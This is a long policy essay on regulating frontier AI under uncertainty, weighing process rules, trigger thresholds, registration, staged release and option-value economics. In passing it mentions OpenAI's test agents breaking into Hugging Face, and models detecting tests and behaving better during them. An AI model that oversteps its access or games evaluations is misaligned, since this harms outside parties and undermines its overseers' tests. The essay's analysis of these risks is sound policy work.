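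The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food makers may use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labeling rules do for food makers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States one. The distinction holds up well, though they probably underrate the combined burden of fifteen duties on a smaller developer.

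By 2025 the two sides agreed on most of what governments should do next. Bommasani's group, now with three more members, also cited tobacco and oil as cases where industry had exploited uncertainty. It recommended four steps that governments can take before anyone is harmed: encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats.

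The two groups still disagree about emphasis. Bommasani's group wants evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines, and warns against relying entirely on compute thresholds. Casper's group thinks such thresholds may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models themselves. Neither group says how much evidence would justify a substantive restriction. Bommasani's group does suggest making that question easier by having governments agree in advance on what they will do if particular evidence appears. People could still agree on the response even if they disagree about whether that evidence will ever appear.

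## The case for preparing now and acting on triggers set in advance

The third view is that governments should acquire information, expert staff and legal powers now, and impose expensive restrictions only if a condition they set in advance is met. A river town does something similar when it installs water gauges and decides in advance how high the water must be before it closes the roads.

### Radical optionality

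*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) develops this view for AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) released the essay in April 2026. Christoph Winter directs the institute, and Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow there.

The case for preparing now starts from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. The third is that some government oversight is inevitable, because the technology would have military as well as civilian uses. The fourth is that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist to start.

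The essay does not defend the first assumption. The fourth matters most to the argument, because a government that could hire experts and write competent rules within a month would have little reason to prepare. It has decent support. Private salaries for AI specialists can be many times what governments pay, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would give governments better information. Developers would publish some information about their models and report more sensitive details confidentially to a government agency. Auditors would later check whether companies followed their own safety policies. Employees could report a serious danger without fear of dismissal, even if the company had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, hire more experts than they currently need, and set voluntary security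 standards to protect model weights from theft. Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

Winter and Bullock think all this would hinder innovation very little, because taxpayers would bear most of the expense. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required companies building the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea.

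The claim of low cost is convincing for reports and whistleblower protection, but less so for audits, which the paper acknowledges are somewhat heavier. The paper also argues that governments should put almost no limit on spending for preparation, since even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the expense. Like the argument from catastrophe, this would justify almost any measure, so it doesn't help governments choose between measures. They have to choose because experts and legislative time are scarce, however much money there is.

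Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might no longer be enough if severe dangers were appearing, and that governments might then need to restrict what developers do. They recommend rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, but leave open what the conditions should be.

### How a trigger works

Legislators writing such a rule must choose an indicator to measure and a threshold, the value at which a duty or power begins. They must also decide who measures the indicator, what the duty or power is, and how it ends.

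Suppose a government worries that a model could help untrained people make a biological weapon. Researchers choose harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and recruit 200 people with no laboratory training. Half can use the model and a search engine, and the other half can use only a search engine without AI features. The indicator is the difference between the two groups' success rates, and the threshold is 20 percentage points.

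In the test, 20 of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 42 of the 100 with it. That difference of 22 points is just above the 20-point threshold, but because the groups are small, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from about 10 to 34 points. If the duty begins only when the whole range is above 20 points, it does not apply to this model. If it begins unless the whole range is below 20, it applies to this model and even to one with a measured difference of only 10 points, because that range reaches about 22. Legislators who choose between these rules are deciding who bears the burden of proof, much as the drafters of a precautionary principle do.

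The developer knows the model best but also wants to sell it, so an independent laboratory or a government institute should probably run the test. If the result was above the threshold, the developer would have to hold the model back until a repeat test with safeguards switched on gave a result below 20 points. The regulator could block the release if the developer refused. The rule might expire after three years unless legislators renewed it.

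A trigger can fail if testers let the comparison group use earlier AI models. Suppose the group uses last year's models, on the grounds that they are already available, and each new model raises the success rate by 15 points over the previous one. The rate climbs from 20 to 65 percent in three years, but the trigger never operates because each test finds only a 15-point gain. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) avoids this problem in her example of a standard for biological risk, which compares a model with existing methods and tools that do not use AI.

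### A stress test on ten incidents

Events after release can also serve as triggers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents called for countries to coordinate ("escalate"), two for sharing information or offering support ("alert"), and three for no international response ("discard").

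An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the rules. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if no one has been harmed: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals model weights, or the developer loses control of a model. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, the assessor looks for a cause shared with earlier incidents, rates the severity of the harm, and, to include near misses, asks whether it could cross borders or become irreversible.

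The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well on harm that accumulates from many small cases. The chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image would have scored too low, so the researchers had to assess the images as a group. Even then, neither this incident nor one involving psychological harm to chatbot users reached the required severity in any one category of harm, yet the researchers rated both "escalate". These ratings seem to have depended as much on the researchers' judgement as on the criteria.

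One discarded incident, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This requirement could delay a system meant to act early, since proof of the AI's role may come long after the plot.

Gomez and colleagues use the exercise to criticise existing laws. Under California's disclosure law, for example, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft and the victims can see the damage, but neither can see that one led to the other. This is a strong argument for triggers based on the dangerous event, such as the theft, rather than on the resulting harm.

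For slow harms spread across millions of users, the researchers suggest tracking the rate of harm and acting when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Regulators would first need agreed categories of harm and continuous data from developers. They would also need to start early, because if they measured the baseline after a harm had become common, its high rate would look normal.

Because the same team wrote the criteria and judged the incidents, and there were only ten incidents, the exercise is better for finding gaps than for estimating how many future incidents the criteria would catch.

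### Registration or approval

A regulator can't apply a trigger to a model it doesn't know about. Hadfield points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but has no register of AI models. In 2023 she and two colleagues proposed a register for the most advanced models, starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest available. Developers would tell the government each model's size, the data and computing power used to train it, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard, and the government would keep the information confidential.

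Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. A developer that failed to register would lose its customers, even if it was a foreign company that the government could not easily fine. Registration could also work as an "off-switch". If one company found a dangerous capability that its competitors had not tested for, the government could suspend the registration of similar models, and buyers would have to stop using them.

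The disclosure part of this scheme is a light burden, but the power to suspend a model is a heavy one. Companies could reasonably ask what would justify using it, and a trigger set in advance would specify that. Suspension would also work badly on models with published weights, because a business can run its own copy without contacting the developer.

Approval before sale is much stricter. A company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go further. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US Food and Drug Administration's system for new medicines would suit frontier AI.

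Several conditions made this workable for drugs. A drug is usually an identifiable molecule, so the regulator knows what it is approving. The companies are few enough to track, and they can hardly hide a clinical trial or sell a new medicine in secret, because hospitals, doctors and insurers are involved. Scientists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens in large groups of patients. Companies also have a reason to behave well, because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product.

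Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A customer can change a model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Blocking a model's release, unlike blocking a drug's, may not prevent harm, because someone could steal the model and use it. Most seriously, there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and testers mainly look for dangers people have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Detection is more promising, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice.

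Even drug regulation is weak once a product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. They note that US drug regulation began in 1906 with inspection and the removal of bad products after sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. Registration could similarly teach AI regulators what they need to know to run an approval system. Carpenter and Ezell concede that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough, which is a serious problem when AI capabilities improve within months.

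A government could combine the two by registering every frontier model and requiring approval only for those that cross a threshold in a test like the laboratory one. This would still miss any danger that nobody knows how to test for.

### Moving the threshold

People who set a threshold in calm conditions may want to change it when a valuable product is about to cross it. Changing it is easiest when a company has made the commitment to itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bounty programme combined. In October the company announced that it had met the goal almost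 three months early. The archive preserves the original wording, so outsiders can notice if the company changes a goal, but Anthropic set this test and judged the result itself.

In November 2026 Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of training by at least six weeks. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using newly trained ones for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

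This step was cautious and costly, but Amodei's account does not suggest that any trigger set in advance required it. The company raised the standard at its own discretion and could lower it the same way. It had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, so it now has more investors to satisfy. They did not punish the decision this time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

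Amodei wants legislation. Under his proposal, Mathur reports, regulators could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a trigger that applied only at release would have come too late.

A threshold written into law is harder to move, but it becomes outdated. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. They would let an agency set and update such definitions, but the agency could then loosen a threshold as quickly as it could tighten one. One reasonable compromise would be to let the agency tighten a threshold at short notice, but require it to publish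 its reasons and wait several months before loosening one.

### Failures of measurement

A trigger can also fail because its indicator stops tracking the danger, as compute thresholds did. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They add that computing power is getting harder to count. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data, or training runs that fail and have to restart. Companies might then arrange their work to stay just below the limit.

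Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies according to, for instance, how much they spend each year on AI research. This is a poor measure of danger, since it would miss a small company with a cheap but capable model, but it is a better way to decide who has to report, because a company's total spending is harder to disguise than the computing power behind one model. Like Casper and colleagues, Ball and Ramakrishnan see gathering evidence as a central purpose of regulation. If so, the duty to disclose has to apply before any test result shows danger, and only the restrictions should wait for such a result.

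Legislators also need to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, perhaps because the model appears to have recognised that it was being tested. If developers may release the model anyway, they have little reason to want better tests. Requiring them to wait would give them a strong reason to help develop better tests, but could keep a harmless model off the market for a long time.

### Powers that nobody uses

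Governments may also let a power decay if the condition for using it does not arise for years, as staff leave, budgets shrink and officials forget the procedure. There is little direct evidence of this for AI because the powers are so new. The nearest case is the Bureau of Industry and Security's reporting rule, which officials abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The cause was a change of government more than gradual decay, but the case shows how easily a power can disappear if it depends on an executive order.

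Winter and Bullock give more attention to the opposite danger, that officials with new powers will use them too readily or against political opponents. They recommend close oversight by elected politicians and deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. This is understandable, but even well-informed officials can't stop a release unless a law allows them to, and Congress may not be able to pass one in time. A narrow power tied to a published trigger would probably be safer than a broad emergency power and more useful than none.

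Regular use would help keep such a power usable. Officials who read developers' reports every few months and test new models would keep their skills even if no model ever crossed a threshold. They could also rehearse the whole procedure once a year with an invented test result, as cybersecurity teams do with simulated attacks.

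## Whether waiting teaches enough to be worth the risk

People who want to wait for evidence before restricting a technology, or to set a trigger for restricting it later, expect governments to know more in future than they do now. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when that expectation is a reason to hold a technology back and when it is a reason to start using it sooner. The answer depends largely on where the new knowledge comes from and whether society can still withdraw the technology by then.

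### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness in thirty years. If the owners leave the land wild, they can still build later, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back. Comparing only the average benefits of building and preserving ignores this difference, so it makes building look better than it is. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Sunstein later drew on the same idea when he advised paying for the ability to prevent irreversible harm.

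The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if somebody will learn something in the meantime. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. If a regulator makes factories buy filters that have no other use, and the pollutant turns out to be harmless, the factories can't get their money back. Quasi-option value can therefore be a reason to postpone a rule as well as to adopt one early.

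### A two-period example

A hypothetical technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 150 in the second period if people are still using it.

| What society does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts at once and can't reverse | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Holds off for one period and learns the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
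| Holds off for one period and learns nothing | Never adopts, because 10 − 0.1 × 150 is a loss | 0 |
| Adopts, learns the truth from use before the harm, and withdraws the technology if it is harmful | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |

The quasi-option value is 9, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If society can't reverse adoption, the best it can do without information is worth 5, so learning the truth adds only 4.

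Early use does best in the table because society always withdraws a harmful technology in time. Suppose withdrawal works only with probability q. When it fails, the second period yields 10 − 150 = −140, so the value of early use is 19 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 140, or 5 + 14q. This exceeds 9, the value of waiting and learning the truth, only if q is greater than 2/7, or about 29 percent.

That threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the size of the harm. For a harm of 1,500, withdrawal has to work at least 93 percent of the time for early use to beat waiting, and for a harm of 15,000, more than 99 percent of the time. A fairly unreliable way of withdrawing a product may therefore be good enough for ordinary harms but not for a catastrophe.

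### When expected learning justifies less caution

The example allows only full use or none, but Hanemann notes that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that when people can choose how far to go, expecting better information later may justify either more or less caution now.

Suppose a country emits a gas that may be harmful, and expects scientists to find out within ten years whether it is. The country could cut emissions now, because the gas stays in the air and the country will regret what it emitted if the gas is harmful. Or it could keep emitting until it knows whether it needs to cut sharply, because cuts made now will be wasted if the gas is harmless.

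Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. In their basic model, scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is how much people prefer receiving a gamble's average value for certain to taking the gamble, and prudence is how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. In economists' most common formula for preferences, the condition holds only if a standard measure of risk aversion is below 1. Many economists assume a higher value, in which case expected learning would be a reason for less prevention today.

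A regulator can hardly measure a whole society's prudence, so this result is of little direct use in setting rules. But it does show that neither side can settle the matter just by arguing that we will know more soon. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) similarly finds that economic theory supports the precautionary principle only under some conditions.

### Learning from time and learning from use

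*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to generative AI. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. The best policy in the model is to let the less dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, so adoption begins slowly and usually speeds up.

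In a November 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with numbers. They assumed a 20 percent initial chance of a disaster, which would take twenty years to appear on average. They also assumed that half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up, and that the damage in each would be one to five times what the sector produces. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Learning is slow in this example, with the chance of a disaster still about 8 percent after twenty years without one.

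In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, if a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. That reasoning is sound for society's total income, but a patient who needed the technology this decade would still be harmed by the delay. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

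Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but accept that early adoption might itself teach something. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators discover a harm only when people use the technology, and are more likely to discover it when more people do.

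Learning from use can justify adopting a technology that is expected to do more harm than good at first. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 100 in harm each period it is used. The regulator gives the second period 90 percent of the weight of the first. Adoption loses 5 on average in the first period, because 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −5. But full use also reveals whether the technology is safe, and if it is, people can keep using it. That adds 0.9 × 0.85 × 10 = 7.65, for an overall expected gain of 2.65. Learning from use therefore raises the highest chance of a technology being harmful that the regulator should accept from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

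When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that the best policy depends on the regulator's initial view of the technology. A regulator who would otherwise approve it should slow adoption, to avoid being stuck with something harmful. One who would otherwise refuse may do better to allow a little use, because favorable evidence could justify wider use later. If the learning can happen in laboratories instead, early use has no value as a source of information, and an optimistic regulator facing an irreversible choice should still delay.

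The disagreement between the two models is therefore mostly about facts. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* says that some harms, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without putting AI on the market. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees that people can learn most of a technology's effects on society only by using it, but adds that governments may lose the power to reverse adoption as the industry grows, which would lower q.

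### Testing on a few users first

A regulator can also allow a small release before a large one. Gans himself recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model such a system in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer can release an AI product to everyone or to a limited group. A larger group is more likely to reveal a problem, but each extra user adds less information than the last. The regulator in the model should allow immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it should require a limited test, and then approve the product or order the developer to withdraw it.

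Economists more often recommend charging companies for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a product is worth $50 million and the regulator thinks it has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. By that estimate, the expected damage is $100 million, which exceeds the product's value, so the developer shouldn't release the product. But if the developer puts the chance at 1 percent, it expects to pay only $10 million in damages and goes ahead. This happens even if the developer could pay the full $1 billion, so the problem is separate from that of companies with too few assets to cover the harm they cause.

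A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate, could stop this release. It would be less effective at producing tests of the right size, because developers with different beliefs would respond differently to the same tax. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew what each developer believed, but more pessimistic developers would then pay less, so every developer would have a reason to feign pessimism. A direct limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes.

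The argument depends on whether the regulator or the developers are right about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's estimate and assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. If the regulator is too pessimistic, compulsory tests will delay useful products.

They also assume that the developer can withdraw a product after the test. If it can't, they advise allowing products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbidding the rest. But testing still seems worthwhile in that case. In the two-period example, suppose society gives the technology to a tenth of its users, who can never give it up, and that this is enough to reveal whether it is safe. The first period yields 1. In the second, full release of a safe technology adds 9 on average, and the chance that a tenth of users are stuck with a harmful one subtracts 1.4.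 The total is 8.6, almost as good as waiting for a perfect laboratory test. But the calculation assumes that a tenth of the users cause a tenth of the harm. That may be about right for bad medical advice, but not for a weapon that a single user could build.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues present it as a real case of the limited testing that their paper models, and say that when they first presented the paper, many people thought such restraint implausible. The project is good evidence that a developer will sometimes limit its own release. But a less worried developer might not have done so, and neither it nor Anthropic would have had a strong reason to choose the test size that was best for everyone else.

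### What tests before release reveal

Frontier AI fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fairly well for some dangers. For example, a developer can find out whether its model can troubleshoot virology procedures without releasing it to customers.

A delay between training a model and using it is usually more informative than a delay before training, because testers can work on the model itself. The 2023 open letter that Gans discusses called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to write shared safety protocols in the meantime. Researchers could have studied existing models during those months, but not models that hadn't been trained. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models for AI research comes after training, though two weeks is a short time to find a danger that nobody has thought of.

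In Gans's model, the only drawback of learning in a laboratory is the time it takes. That is hard to accept for AI agents after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's test revealed a dangerous behaviour but harmed an outside company. Regulators who rely on tests before release may therefore also need rules about how developers run them.

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect the test and behave better during it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If a test would catch nine out of ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If it would catch only four out of ten, because the others detect the test, the chance is still about 6 percent. Running the same test again may add little evidence, since a model that detected it once will probably do so again.

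These error rates greatly change the value of waiting. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 9 when society learned the truth for certain. It is worth 7.6 with the test that catches nine out of ten harmful technologies, and only 0.6 with the test that catches four out of ten. Adopting irreversibly was worth 5, so waiting for the poor test is worse than adopting immediately. When the possible harm is much larger, however, poor tests are a reason for developers to withhold a dangerous model. If the harm is 1,500 instead of 150, even a clean result from the better test isn't enough to justify adoption, and society should keep the technology off the market until it has a better test or a reliable way to withdraw it.

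### What only use reveals

Other harms depend on what large numbers of people do with a product. A tester could have found out that Grok would produce a sexualised image of a real person, but could hardly have predicted how many such images users would ask for.

Gans points out that short trials can also mislead in either direction. A school trial might show that students make less effort when AI can do their assignments, but end too soon to show the benefits of several years of personal tuition. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. He thinks laboratory learning works better when the process being tested stays the same after release, as it mostly does with medicines and building materials.

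OpenAI's Sam Altman takes this position further. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, he expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology, but said that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". He has an obvious interest in shipping products, but he is probably right about harms that appear quickly, do limited damage in each case, and come from a service the company can change the next day.

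Learning from use works badly when the harm is slow. By the time asbestos cancers appeared, withdrawing the material couldn't help workers who had already breathed in the fibres. If reliance on AI tools gradually weakens critical thinking, wide use might do much of its damage before anyone could measure it. Researchers could get an answer sooner by starting to follow groups of users now, but they couldn't speed up a harm that takes ten years to develop.

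Waiting for evidence of harm works worst for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, because the first unmistakable evidence might be an attack. A developer can still learn something from failed attempts, but only if it can see how people use its model and monitors what they ask for. The public learned of the largely automated break-in of 2025 through such monitoring.

### Whether a release can be undone

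A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can change the model's safeguards or switch it off, so q is fairly high at first, but it may fall as hospitals and banks come to depend on the model. Anyone who had already obtained working instructions for a weapon from the model would also still have them after it was switched off.

Published weights are different because nobody can recall the copies. For most purposes q is then close to zero, and early use in the two-period example is worth only 5, compared with 9 for waiting and learning the truth. Publication also removes much of the opportunity to learn from use, because the developer receives no requests to monitor when an attacker runs a copy on his own computers.

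This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as a hosted service. The developer could host the model first, watch what happens for some months, and publish the weights if nothing serious goes wrong. But users can remove safeguards from published weights, so the absence of serious problems with the safeguards in place may be weak evidence of what people would do without them. Testers would also need to examine a version with the safeguards removed.

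Holding back weights also limits learning, because outside researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights. A developer could give a few research groups access under strict security, but it would be choosing its own critics unless a regulator or other independent body selected the groups. Delaying release matters less for a model well behind the frontier if the weights of more capable models are already public.

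Even if a release can't be undone, society may still be able to reduce the damage. Gans's suggestions include investing in cybersecurity and trusted sources of information. In the two-period example, defences that cut the harm from 150 to 100 would raise the value of irreversible adoption from 5 to 10, slightly more than the 9 from waiting and learning the truth. Gans finds that if regulators learn from reversible use, such defences also reduce the benefit of rushing to learn, because there is less damage left to avoid. Defences take time to build, so a delay before publication could be worthwhile if somebody used it to build them, even if the tests taught nobody anything.

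## How often early alarms have been wrong, and what they cost

A government dealing with a latent risk can make two kinds of mistake. It can restrict something that later proves safe (a false alarm, or false positive), or fail to restrict something that later proves dangerous (a false negative).

The harm from a false alarm is hard to count because it consists mostly of benefits that people never receive. If a regulator wrongly blocks a medicine, the patients it would have saved are recorded as dying of their disease, and their families don't know that a rule made any difference. Failing to restrict a dangerous product, by contrast, usually leaves victims whom doctors and courts can eventually count. Historical records therefore probably understate the harm from false alarms, though they also miss some failures to restrict because nobody has yet traced the harm to its cause.

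Even an accurate count of false alarms wouldn't show whether regulators were too cautious. Suppose that restricting a safe product costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, while leaving a dangerous one on the market costs $9 billion more than restricting it. The regulator should then restrict any product with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it restricts ten products that each have a 20 percent chance, about eight will turn out to be safe, at a cost of $8 billion, but restricting the other two will save $18 billion. Restricting all ten is therefore sensible even though most of the restrictions will prove unnecessary, and a regulator whose restrictions almost never prove unnecessary may be waiting too long to act.

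In this arithmetic, every product is either safe or dangerous. The US National Academies say this simplification helps show why the harms of the two errors need balancing, but that real problems are seldom so simple. A rule can address a real danger and still be far too strict.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which governments had ignored early warnings. Its editors also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 sequel. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had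 described as false alarms, most of them from a handful of works.

Hansen and Tickner found only four cases that met both of their conditions. A regulator had to have taken a binding measure against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles.

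| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

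This is good evidence that critics of regulation have often called real risks false alarms. Their lists of false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

The analysis is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its method used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He was responding to the first version, which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had published in the same journal. The objection has some merit. The analysis counted a case as a real risk if there was a hazard and some exposure to it, whether or not the rule was proportionate. It counted a case as a false alarm only if there was strong evidence of safety, which is hard to obtain for almost anything. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on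 Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

The result therefore depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them had led to regulation and eventually proved harmless, 36 of the 88 cases, or 41 percent, would be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

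Even if all 88 cases were classified perfectly, they wouldn't give the error rate of early action, because they are a collection of complaints and not a sample of early restrictions. The list would leave out a minor rule that was unnecessary but never became controversial, and an early rule that everyone agrees was right. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. But the agency's editors chose the cases for the 2001 collection because they were missed dangers, so that collection can't show how common missed dangers are either.

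### What the four false alarms cost

The most expensive of the four was a vaccination programme. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. He said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

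The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme cost federal, state and local governments about $124 million, and the lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million.

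Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was unreasonable given what officials knew, and a rough calculation supports them. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar loss, any chance of a pandemic above about 11 percent justified spending $224 million. The calculation leaves out the harm from side effects and the possibility of a much worse pandemic.

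But officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, as one member of the government's advisory committee suggested. According to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed this. The director of the Center for Disease Control reportedly thought that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. He may have been right, but a stockpile would have avoided most of the injuries and lawsuits.

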